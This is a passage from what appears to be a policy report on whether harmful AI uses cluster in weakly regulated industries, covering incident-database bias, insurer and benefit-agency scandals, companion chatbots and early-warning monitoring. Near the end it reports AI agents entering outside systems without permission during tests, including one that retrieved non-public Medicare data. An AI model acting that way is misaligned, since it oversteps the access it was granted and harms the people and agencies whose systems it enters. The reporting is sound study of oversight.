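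A researcher could still pick out incidents from the four industries by hand. Ledford (2025) did this for harm to workers in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* Ledford searched the 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database for terms such as "hiring" and "scheduling", read the 126 matches, and judged that 57 concerned labour. Nobody appears to have done the same for supplements or gambling. It would take perhaps a few weeks, but the result would still depend on which harms had been recorded in the database.

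### Why raw counts mislead

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that incident collections typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence". Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition.

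Modest differences at each filter compound into a large difference in how many cases are recorded. If 90% of cases pass each of the six filters, 53% reach the database, compared with fewer than 5% if 60% pass each one.

Suppose lightly supervised sector A has 40 reported incidents and a 5% reporting rate, while closely supervised sector B has 100 reported incidents and a 50% rate. The true totals are then about 800 in A and 200 in B, so A has four times as much harm despite having fewer reports. The 5% rate is a guess, so the next table shows the results for other rates. In the table, A has 40 million customers and $10 billion in revenue, while B has 20 million customers and $100 billion in revenue. All the numbers are invented.

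| Sector and reporting rate | Estimated incidents | Per million customers | Per $1 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5% | 800 | 20 | 80 |
| A, 10% | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| A, 20% | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| A, 50% | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| B, 50% | 200 | 10 | 2 |

Per customer, A is worse than B if its reporting rate is below 10% and better if the rate is above 10%. Nobody knows the reporting rate for supplements precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below such a threshold. Per dollar, A is worse than B at any reporting rate. An analyst who chose the denominator after seeing the data could therefore support either conclusion.

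Epidemiologists can estimate the total number of cases, including unrecorded ones, from the overlap between two independent lists. If one list contains 40 cases, another contains 60, and 3 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 60 ÷ 3, or 800. For AI harm, one list could come from an incident database and the other from complaints to a consumer agency. Two incident databases would be a poor choice because they draw on much of the same news, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also sensitive to the number of matches, since three more in this example would halve it.

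The known biases mostly hide the kind of harm these industries might cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gives children's growing dependency on AI as an example of slow harm that databases probably undercount. A gambler losing a little more each month because of well-chosen bonuses is a similar case. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news coverage gives less attention to risks from how people interact with AI than to some other risks. But a deepfake of a celebrity selling crypto is newsworthy, so the bias doesn't always direct attention towards well-regulated sectors.

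Trends over time have the same problem. According to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), reports of malicious use rose eightfold after 2022. Atherton told Booth, however, that the general rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny. But journalists may stop covering ordinary cases as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this underreporting now heavily outweighs the extra attention.

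All this is a good reason to distrust a low count for supplements, but not to assume that the true number is high.

### Serious harm where rules were dense

Detailed investigations of individual cases are more informative than the counts, and several of the worst involve heavily regulated institutions.

American insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal health scheme for older people, need a state licence and a federal contract, and must offer several levels of appeal. UnitedHealth's plans used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families who sued in November 2023 allege that the company stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, whatever the patient's doctor advised. UnitedHealth says the tool is used to guide care planning, not to decide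 coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead.

A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict. The lawsuit's claim that the tool is wrong 90% of the time is weaker evidence, because it relies on refusals that patients appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

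The insurer Cigna used a much simpler system, PxDx, which relied on a lookup list and wasn't AI in any useful sense. It checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the conditions for which Cigna would pay for a given test, and company doctors then signed off refusals in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment and applies only after treatment.

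Neither was Robodebt, the scheme Australia used between 2015 and 2019 to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The system would treat A$13,000 as undeclared income from the time on benefits, and the person had to find old payslips to disprove it.

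Through its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. It later refunded the money it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. The AI Incident Database lists Robodebt, even though its calculation consisted of one division and a comparison.

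The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being able to see why those applications had scored highly.

Officials used the model to select whom to check, but most of the financial damage came from a harsh reading of the law. Parents had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes, and the courts upheld this until 2019. Many families got into trouble before the model existed or through fraud investigations that didn't depend on it. Early estimates were of about 26,000 wronged families, and later counts are higher. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the Dutch data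 protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality.

### Weak oversight or people who can't object?

A supporter of the concentration claim could reply, with some justification, that these systems had little oversight even though their sectors had plenty of rules. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt's income averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation, but the department went ahead. When tribunals ruled against individual debt claims, the department didn't appeal, so it avoided a binding precedent. In the United States, federal rules requiring Medicare Advantage plans to base refusals on each patient's circumstances took effect only in 2024.

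But this defence could be used against any counterexample, because every harmful system lacked effective oversight in the sense that nobody stopped it. If oversight were scored before looking at the harm, American health insurance would probably score about as high as banking. Benefit agencies are harder to score because the same government writes the rules, applies them and decides whether to punish itself.

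In all these cases, the people harmed couldn't easily object or leave. A patient in a nursing home can't switch insurers that week, and a family that depends on benefits can't choose another tax office. Formal rights didn't help much. Medicare Advantage plans refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of those refusals, although they won at least partly in 81.7% of the appeals. With so few appeals, an insurer that wrongly refuses care usually won't have to reverse its decision.

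Company disclosures fit this explanation too. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the stock-market filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself. They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to independent news media, where no single victim can hold the company to account. These figures measure disclosure rather than how often companies cause harm, but they suggest that companies attend to people who can hold them to account. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, attribute companies' reluctance to report incidents to the legal and reputational risks of doing so.

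The powerlessness of the people harmed doesn't explain the fake doctors used to sell supplements as well. People who buy beetroot powder can stop buying it, and many aren't poor. They don't object because they don't know the doctor is invented. So there seem to be two problems. Institutions with power over people can harm them openly with a bad automated decision, while sellers without that power have to deceive them. Weak oversight matters more for the deceptive sellers, because a regulator that rarely checks is unlikely to find them. Institutions are easy to find, so it matters more whether the people they affect can hold them to account.

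The two explanations also overlap, because redress is one of the five elements of oversight. Scoring redress by how many people use it, rather than by whether a procedure exists, would lower the scores of insurers and benefit agencies. That change would be reasonable if the analyst made it in advance for every sector.

### Companion and wellness chatbots

The concentration claim was based on industries that already looked bad, so a product from outside them gives a fairer test. Chatbots sold for companionship or emotional support had almost no supervision in the United States in 2024. Their makers needed no licence and faced no product review or inspections. General consumer law and private lawsuits offered some sanctions and redress, so an oversight score of 2 out of 10 seems reasonable, compared with 3 for supplements.

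The regulatory gap for chatbots resembles the one for supplements. A developer that claims its chatbot treats depression needs the FDA's permission, while one that promises "wellness" generally doesn't. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions.

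In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several such suits, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died, his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT, and other families followed. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

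State laws came quickly by legislative standards. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy unless a licensed professional is in charge. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California has had similar rules since January 2026, with extra protection for minors, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

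The companion chatbot cases fit the concentration claim but don't test it well. AI is the whole product, so any harm the product causes counts as AI harm, whereas supplements and payday loans can harm people without AI. Companion chatbots would therefore have a high rate of AI harm under almost any rules.

Estimates of harm per conversation are more useful. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it when American users sought support.

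| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful or inadequate responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations | 60% | 33% |

The estimates imply that total harm grew by about two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by nearly half, whereas counting database entries would suggest a sixfold rise in harm. The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that may behave worse, and OpenAI measured responses in especially challenging conversations, so both shares are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues' own model gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while the risk per conversation fell.

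ChatGPT's estimated share of inadequate responses fell from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October, before New York's law took effect. If the fall is real, state laws on companion chatbots can't explain most of it. The changes came with new versions of the model, at a time of lawsuits and bad publicity. The figures don't show whether OpenAI was responding to the threat of damages or would have made the improvements anyway.

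Comparing states won't help much either, because a company can easily give every American user the version California requires. Researchers could instead send the same scripted conversations every month to large companies' apps and to small apps that regulators are unlikely to notice. If only the large companies' apps improve after a new law, enforcement probably matters.

### How the concentration claim holds up

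The claim makes four predictions, and the evidence so far settles only part of one.

| Prediction | Verdict | Study that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly governed sectors have more harmful AI for their size | Some support for fraud, none for automated decisions | Read a random sample of complaints to one agency, without knowing the sector, and judge whether AI was used |
| Within a sector, less supervised firms misuse AI more | Untested | Open matching accounts at licensed and offshore casinos, stage the same losses, and count the bonuses |
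| Harmful uses appear there first | Doubtful for automated decisions, open for generative AI | Date the first harmful and first harmless use of one tool in every sector |
| Harmful uses respond when rules change | Untested | Track crypto kiosk losses as states adopt limits at different times, and check whether scammers switch to other payments |

The Dutch tax authority was using its model by 2013, before any of the harmful AI uses described in the four industries began.

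The rival explanations do about as well as the claim, and each seems to fit a different part of the evidence.

| Rival explanation | Verdict | Study that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The sectors are digital and rich in data | Plausible for predictive AI, since insurers and tax offices are too | Compare payday shops and lending apps under the same state law |
| High margins pay for it | Little evidence either way | Count invented experts in advertisements for expensive and cheap supplements |
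| Harmful AI follows vulnerable people | Strong for insurers and benefit agencies, weaker for scams | Appeal a random half of an insurer's refusals automatically and see whether its staff refuse less |
| Commissions reward it | The best fit for invented doctors | Compare a brand's own advertisements with its affiliates' |
| Fraud was already there | Probably not the whole story in crypto | Measure whether total fraud grew faster in weakly governed sectors once generative tools became cheap |

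Harmful uses of AI in general probably don't concentrate where regulation is weakest. Automated decisions have done some of their worst documented damage in institutions with extensive rules. But it is more likely than not that people who use generative AI to deceive customers favour markets that are easy to enter and that regulators seldom check. Even in those markets, commission payments and weak policing by online platforms may matter more than the industry's rules.

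The complaint study would change this conclusion the most, and it wouldn't cost much. People reading the complaints could separate scammers who used AI from those who only advertised it, which the FBI's tag can't do. About 2,000 complaints that mention crypto and 2,000 that don't would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the FBI's data, and probably a gap half that size.

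## Using these industries as early-warning sites

Even if harmful uses of AI don't concentrate in these industries, a few early cases there could give other sectors warning. Public health agencies have monitored a few well-chosen places in a similar way for decades.

### What makes a good site

Sentinel surveillance relies on a small group of clinics or hospitals that agree to report all their cases of certain conditions. Under universal reporting, by contrast, every doctor must report every case of a disease. *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance* explains that health authorities can give the few sentinel sites more attention and get more detailed data from them. For example, a sentinel clinic can swab each flu patient to identify the virus, which would be impossible across a whole country.

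A few sites can track a common illness well but may miss a rare one. *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data*, which covers COVID-19 in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, warns that sentinel data may match universal data less well for intensive care admissions and deaths, because the numbers are small and the chosen sites may not represent the rest.

Health agencies often put surveillance sites where the risk is highest. *Criteria for selecting sentinel unit locations in a surveillance system* also favours places with data from earlier projects, since a longer record makes a sudden rise easier to recognise. *A human sentinel surveillance framework for comprehensive exposure assessment* adds that sites should measure in a standard way and supply data continuously. When Indonesia set up surveillance for severe respiratory infections in 2013, it first narrowed 2,165 hospitals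 to those that had taken part in earlier schemes and had an acceptable record (*Application of WHO’s guideline for the selection of sentinel sites*, Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014).

Supplements are probably the best of the four industries for monitoring the use of generative AI, because anyone can collect the advertisements. Crypto is better for following money. Lending apps and online casinos can show each customer something different, so an outsider would need many test accounts to learn much.

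### Setting up a watch

The procedure below has five steps. The numbers in the example are invented.

1. **Choose one practice.** "Harmful AI" is too broad to count. "Supplement advertisements presented by a doctor who doesn't exist" is narrow enough.
2. **Define the signal.** Two people should score the same advertisement the same way. AI-generated video is getting harder to recognise, but a medical register either lists a doctor or doesn't. That was one of the checks in Dirga's *Melbourne doctor promoting unapproved drugs is an AI fake* (2025), from the fact-checking service of the Australian news agency AAP.
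3. **Fix a threshold in advance.** Suppose the watcher draws 500 supplement advertisements at random each week and raises the alarm if at least 10 have an invented doctor two weeks running. If the true share is 1%, chance alone will produce 10 or more in about 3% of weeks, and in two given weeks running about 0.1% of the time. If the true share rises to 3%, any two weeks will trigger the alarm about 87% of the time.
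4. **Name who must act, and how.** For example, the drug regulator could have 30 days to check a sample of prescription drug advertisements and publish the result.
5. **Record the lead time.** The watcher has to sample a closely supervised sector in the same way from the same day. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the practice arrived there later or somebody looked there later.

The last step is easy to skip because it means paying to watch a sector where nothing seems to be happening.

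Several kinds of data already exist, though none was designed for this purpose.

| Data | What a watcher can see | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising libraries | The advertiser, the video and the wording | Ordinary posts don't appear, and the US version of Meta's library gives no view counts for most advertisements |
| Complaint files | Money lost, and what the victim noticed | Victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI, and annual totals come out months late |
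| Adverse event reports | Injuries that may be linked to a product | The advertisement is usually missing |
| Blockchain records | Payments, almost immediately | They cover only crypto and don't show the sales pitch |

State officials already use advertising libraries. The Pennsylvania Attorney General (2025) published a letter to Meta about weight-loss drug advertisements, with footnotes that link to individual entries in Meta's library.

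Adverse event reports are poorly suited to detecting harm from AI-generated doctors. American supplement companies must tell the FDA about serious reactions to their products. But if a diabetic stops taking insulin after watching a video, the harm comes from the lack of insulin, and the supplement itself may be harmless. A hospital would probably record a diabetic emergency and never learn about the video.

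The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database accepts complaints from anyone, so despite its name it works more like universal reporting. A true sentinel scheme might recruit 20 bank branches or advice centres and pay them to ask every fraud victim the same questions about AI.

### Six months' warning, or none?

AI-generated doctors are a good test of whether supplements give early warning, because reporters have found them selling both supplements and prescription drugs. The earliest press report that Science Feedback cites is from March 2025, when Rolling Stone described such videos selling unproven supplements. The earliest clearly dated case involving prescription drugs appears to be "Dr Elaine Tremblay", whose Facebook page Dirga exposed on 3 October 2025. She supposedly led a team of weight-loss specialists in Melbourne, but the page was run from Hong Kong and falsely advertised a drug as approved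 by Australia's medicines regulator.

Those dates give a lead of six or seven months. But the Tremblay page took its name in June 2025, and if it was already selling drugs by then, the lead could be cut to three months. The starting date is just as uncertain. Daily Dot's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ are scamming TikTok with fake credentials and bad advice* reports that AI avatars with invented medical careers had been giving health tips on TikTok since late 2024. As early as August 2023, Media Matters ran an article about deepfake doctors selling "sketchy health products". Counting from then would stretch the lead to just over two years, but only because nobody has searched 2023's prescription drug advertisements as carefully.

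The lead also depends on what counts as a comparable case. In *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked “Before-and-After” Photos*, Dupré found that Medvi had used AI to put new faces on old weight-loss photographs and pass them off as pictures of its patients. One real doctor on its website said he had nothing to do with the company. The article also seems to date from 2025, so counting invented patients as well as invented doctors might shorten the lead further.

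A stricter definition would have the opposite effect. If only licensed drug makers and pharmacies count, the practice may not have spread at all. The seller behind Dr Tremblay was evading drug regulation, and so were the people in Ryan's *TikTok removes AI weight loss ads from fake Boots account*. They used AI-generated staff of Boots, a British pharmacy chain, to advertise prescription-only drugs, which is illegal in Britain. TikTok removed the videos after Boots complained. In both cases, the sellers used invented experts to promote a closely supervised product, but they ignored the supervision.

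The gap of six or seven months probably reflects where reporters looked more than how the practice spread. These dates record when somebody noticed or published a case, and many cases never become public. The head of the American Medical Association told Axios (*Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem*, 2026) that embarrassment probably keeps some impersonated doctors quiet. Several investigations also started with supplements before moving on to other products. A marketer who has already made a convincing fake doctor can use it to sell a different product the same day, so there is little reason to expect a delay of months.

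Counting old advertisements by date could settle the matter, but much of the evidence is probably gone. Meta's ad library generally keeps ordinary commercial advertisements for a year after they last ran in the European Union, but only while they are running in the United States.

Even if the lead was real, it was too short for the authorities to use. In December 2025, about nine months after the Rolling Stone report, 35 attorneys general wrote to Meta about weight-loss advertisements, according to Drug Discovery and Development (2026). Some of the advertisements featured AI-generated nurses and pharmacists, according to the Illinois Attorney General, and the coalition asked Meta to accept prescription drug advertisements only for FDA-approved drugs. The FDA had started a crackdown on misleading drug advertisements in September and sent thousands of letters within six months, more than in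 the previous decade. Prescription drugs therefore had a regulator that could act at scale, but there was no system to warn it about invented doctors.

### How many alarms would be false?

An alarm can also be wrong because the practice never spreads. Whether officials should act on it depends on three numbers: the share of harmful practices that spread (the base rate, b), the share of those that the site flags (the detection rate, d), and the share of the others that it flags by mistake (the false-alarm rate, f). The share of flagged practices that will in fact spread is:

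b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose watchers follow 200 harmful practices over several years, and 20 of them would eventually spread to other sectors. The table compares a loose threshold with a strict one, again with invented numbers.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading practices flagged | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Other practices flagged | 36 of 180 (20%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
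| Total flagged | 52 | 19 |
| Share of flagged practices that would spread | 31% | 53% |

With the loose threshold, more than two thirds of the alarms are false. The strict threshold gives more reliable alarms but misses half of the practices that matter.

When the base rate is low, most alarms are false, as in the detection of problem gamblers. If only 2% of practices spread, about 8% of the loose threshold's alarms would be right, compared with 63% if 30% spread. Nobody knows the base rate for harmful uses of AI. To estimate it, somebody would have to keep a list of worrying practices that did not spread, and these seldom make the news.

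An early-warning site with many false alarms can still be useful if responding costs little. If 31% of alarms are correct, responding is worthwhile when the harm prevented after a correct alarm is worth more than about 3.25 times the cost of one response. Checking a few hundred advertisements in another sector would easily meet that threshold, but writing a new law probably wouldn't, so the first alarm should lead to more checking.

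### Patent medicines before 1906

The best historical parallel to AI-generated doctors is the American trade in patent medicines, branded remedies sold without a prescription. AIHP, a pharmacy history institute, notes that no federal law regulated their advertising at the start of the twentieth century. In *The Great American Fraud*, Adams (1905) estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on them that year.

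Sellers needed endorsements then too. An agent for Paine's Celery Compound offered a Chicago newspaper a full-page advertisement if it could supply testimonials from local politicians. The paper sent reporters to collect them. Several politicians later admitted they had never tasted the product but liked the idea of appearing in print as "prominent citizens".

More than two years before Adams wrote about the danger, chemists at New York City's health department had found dangerous amounts of cocaine in several catarrh powders. The department never published the results. Adams considered the department efficient but overworked, and reported that its commissioner was by then planning to act.

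Newspapers had a financial reason to keep quiet. F. J. Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure, printed a clause in red on his advertising contracts cancelling them if a state passed a hostile law. When one legislator proposed such a law, Cheney boasted, Cheney reminded about forty papers of the clause, and every one of them ran an article the next week. Other large firms copied the idea.

The warning eventually helped to change the law. Congress passed the first federal Food and Drugs Act in 1906, a few months after Adams's series ended and after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had caused outrage about meat-packing. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who led the campaign, had been arguing for such a law since 1883. The act banned misbranded medicines but didn't cover newspaper advertising.

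This precedent for early-warning sites is only half a success. Officials and journalists used the warning to deal with patent medicines, but there is little sign that anyone used it to protect customers of other industries. The health department's experience also shows that good data isn't enough. Its chemists had a clear signal, but nobody was required to publish it or act on it by a given date.

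### Casinos before consumer apps

Casino player tracking looks more like an early warning for other industries. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied it for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). When a player inserts a loyalty card into a slot machine, the casino can record every bet, win and loss, and how fast the player presses the buttons. By 2012 nearly 70% of American casino customers belonged to loyalty schemes. Schüll's *The Touch-point Collective* describes how one chain, Harrah's, divided its customers into 90 groups and marketed to each differently.

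Casinos could also act on the data while somebody was playing. One company estimated each customer's "pain point", the moment when losses would make them leave, and sent an employee called a luck ambassador to offer a bonus just before they reached it. In June 2015 Schüll warned that similar techniques were appearing in banking, online education and programmes that encourage people to take their medication. She gave the warning in an interview with Selinger, *Inside the casino, the house is always watching*, years before generative AI made personal messages cheap to produce.

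Some of the first people to use the warning wanted to copy the casinos' methods. Leslie reports in *The scientists who make apps addictive* that an online education company approached Schüll because it liked the idea of luck ambassadors for students who were about to give up. She was also invited to a conference on habit formation, and Nir and Far's *Habit Summit Video Access* lists her as a speaker alongside product designers and investors.

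Regulators were slower, and Schüll told Selinger that members of gaming boards generally had no idea how the algorithms worked. In March 2026, 14 years after her book, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing their platforms to be addictive (Janjevic, 2026, *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case*). A law professor quoted in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* compared the platforms to a slot machine that buzzes in your pocket. The comparison had clearly caught on by then, but there is no evidence that Schüll's warning led to the lawsuit.

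App designers also probably did not learn these methods mainly from casinos. Casinos took player tracking from airline and credit card reward schemes in the 1980s. Leslie traces much of app design to B. J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher who proposed in 1997 that software could use psychology to change behaviour. Slot machines and social media both rely on unpredictable rewards, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner had studied in rats decades earlier, so casinos and apps may have had a common source.

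Unusually good data explains the casinos' early start better than weak regulation does. One gambling executive boasted of "hundreds of touch points a week or month" with customers. Casinos had licences, and the law forbade them to change a game's odds mid-session, although Schüll described patents designed to get around that rule. Someone looking for the next such technique should probably watch businesses with detailed behavioural data, whether or not their regulators are weak.

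### What these sites would have missed

Monitoring all four industries would have missed some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission while AI companies were testing the agents or using them internally. The companies found the incidents in their own records.

Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Its pre-release checks had not shown that the models might misbehave this seriously.

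Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests. So outsiders can catch such behaviour too, if they have access to the models.

In OpenAI's case, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026 and retrieved data that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, and that the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Australia's prime minister called the direct consequences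 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Monitoring supplement advertisements or crypto payments would not have revealed these problems, because the agents weren't trying to sell anything and one of the targets was a government agency. An early-warning site for this kind of harm has to be inside the AI companies or with testers who can see how the models behave. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its transcripts and interview its staff.

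Monitoring weakly governed industries would also give poor warning of harmful automated decisions, since insurers and benefit agencies were making such decisions early on.

### Those who should report seldom have to

Australia plans to penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" tell the government about cybersecurity incidents. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new AI laws are expected to start in 2027. But a duty to report doesn't guarantee speed. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, reported 71% of 165 data breaches at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the agency after recording its incident.

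The four industries have even weaker duties to report harm and keep records. A supplement company must report serious injuries, but it doesn't have to list its products with the FDA or save the videos its affiliates make. An offshore casino has no regulator to report to in its customers' country, and an anonymous smart contract may have no company behind it. Indonesia started with hospitals that had a good reporting record. Anyone who used the same rule to choose sites for monitoring AI harm would pick banks and drug makers rather than these four industries.

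Anyone monitoring these industries therefore has to get most of the data from test accounts and from other businesses that deal with the sellers, such as advertising platforms, card companies and crypto exchanges. Regulators can find most of these businesses and require them to keep records. But a card company can't see the video that persuaded a customer to buy, and the platform that showed the video can't tell whether the customer then stopped taking insulin.

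## Choosing between closing gaps and regulating model capabilities

A regulator that learns of a harmful practice still has to decide whom to regulate. If a seller advertises with a video of an invented doctor, the regulator could target the seller, the platform that shows the video or the company whose model made it. Use-based rules would apply to the seller, and capability-based rules to the model's developer. A government can have both, but a rule aimed at the wrong company may be expensive without preventing much harm.

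### Four questions about a harm

The answers to four questions settle most of the choice.

1. Does the harm need an advanced model? If an old or free model is good enough, rules for the newest models will hardly affect it, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.
2. Is there a user of the AI whom the law can reach? Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction. If the user is anonymous or abroad, the regulator has to find a company that the user depends on.
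3. Is the harm reversible? A refund can make up for lost money, but nothing makes up for a death. Irreversible harms justify more prevention, even though prevention also blocks some harmless uses.
4. Would the practice simply move? If so, the rule should target something that is hard to replace.

Here is how four cases compare.

| | Fake doctor | Crypto scam | Tailored betting offer | Large cyberattack |
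|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an advanced model? | No | Seldom | No | Increasingly |
| User within reach? | Sometimes, through the brand | Rarely | Yes, if licensed | Rarely |
| Reversible? | The payment is, damage to health may not be | Only if somebody freezes the money quickly | Partly | Often not |
| Would it move? | Very easily | Very easily | Partly, to offshore sites | Yes, to other models |
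| Where to start | Platforms and brands | Platforms, exchanges and banks | Gambling rules | Developers, and the systems under attack |

Rules for advanced models would do little about the fake doctor. A video costs about $10 to make with tools already on sale. Even if new safeguards forced marketers to use clumsier tools and raised the cost to $100, anyone expecting a few thousand dollars in commission would pay it. The brand is a better target because it has to take payments and ship a product, although some brands are anonymous companies. The platform is a better target still because it can stop the video before a diabetic sees it.

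A crypto scammer ships no product and is usually in another country, so the companies regulators can reach are those that carry the messages and the money. Speed matters more here than the size of any penalty, because an exchange that freezes a transfer within the hour may save the victim's money, while a conviction three years later probably won't recover it.

The betting offer is the easiest case for use-based regulation because a regulator can identify a licensed operator and revoke its licence. The operator could choose the same customers without AI, so a rule about who may receive a bonus makes more sense than a rule about the model. The main doubt is whether customers would move to offshore operators, where no such rule applies.

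A large cyberattack is different in almost every way. The model's skill matters a lot, the attacker may be unreachable, and a hospital can't undo the days it spent without its records. The developer may be the only company regulators can reach in time. In the agent incidents of 2026, AI companies were running their own models, so the developer and the user were the same. But restricting one developer's model helps only until a comparable model is freely available, and the vulnerable systems need repairing in any case.

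Curl and Rozenshtein attribute the pattern to how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any context, but a persuasive email can be either fraud or ordinary marketing. Rules for chips and computing power, near the start of the supply chain, are blunt because nobody there knows what the customer will do. Deployers, the companies that turn models into products, and the platforms that distribute the results usually know more about the use.

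### What each instrument does, and where it fails

Sector rules make use of the knowledge and staff a regulator already has. A gambling commission, for example, understands bonuses and has inspectors. Curl and Rozenshtein call this layer "one of the most promising regulatory targets". Sector rules work less well where sectors overlap. A health chatbot that also answers insurance questions may face two sets of rules or be covered by neither, and a bet sold as a financial contract may fall under a different agency. Regulators can also grow too close to the industry they supervise.

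General consumer law has no such boundaries. A seller who invents a doctor is deceiving customers whether or not AI made the video. Some legislatures, including California's with its recent AB 316, have stopped defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. But consumer law mostly works after the harm, and victims bear the loss until they are compensated. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $40 tub of powder, and a judgment against a company that has already closed is worth nothing.

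Platforms and payment firms can act sooner. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act already requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, once notified. Congress could create a similar duty for videos of invented doctors, though a platform penalized only for leaving videos up will probably take down some honest ones too. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment firms to refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. That gives both firms a reason to look for fraud. The scheme doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments, which gives scammers another reason to ask for them.

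In the casino test, some chatbots named unlicensed sites far more readily than others, which suggests that safeguards inside models can work. Their weakness is that they depend on guessing the user's purpose. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 malicious ones and refuses 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one. That ratio may be acceptable for blocking help with a biological weapon, but it would be far too high for advertising copy.

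A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training, so that the model has fewer abilities for people to misuse. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as many tasks, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Leaving out the material therefore removed much less hacking ability than general progress had added.

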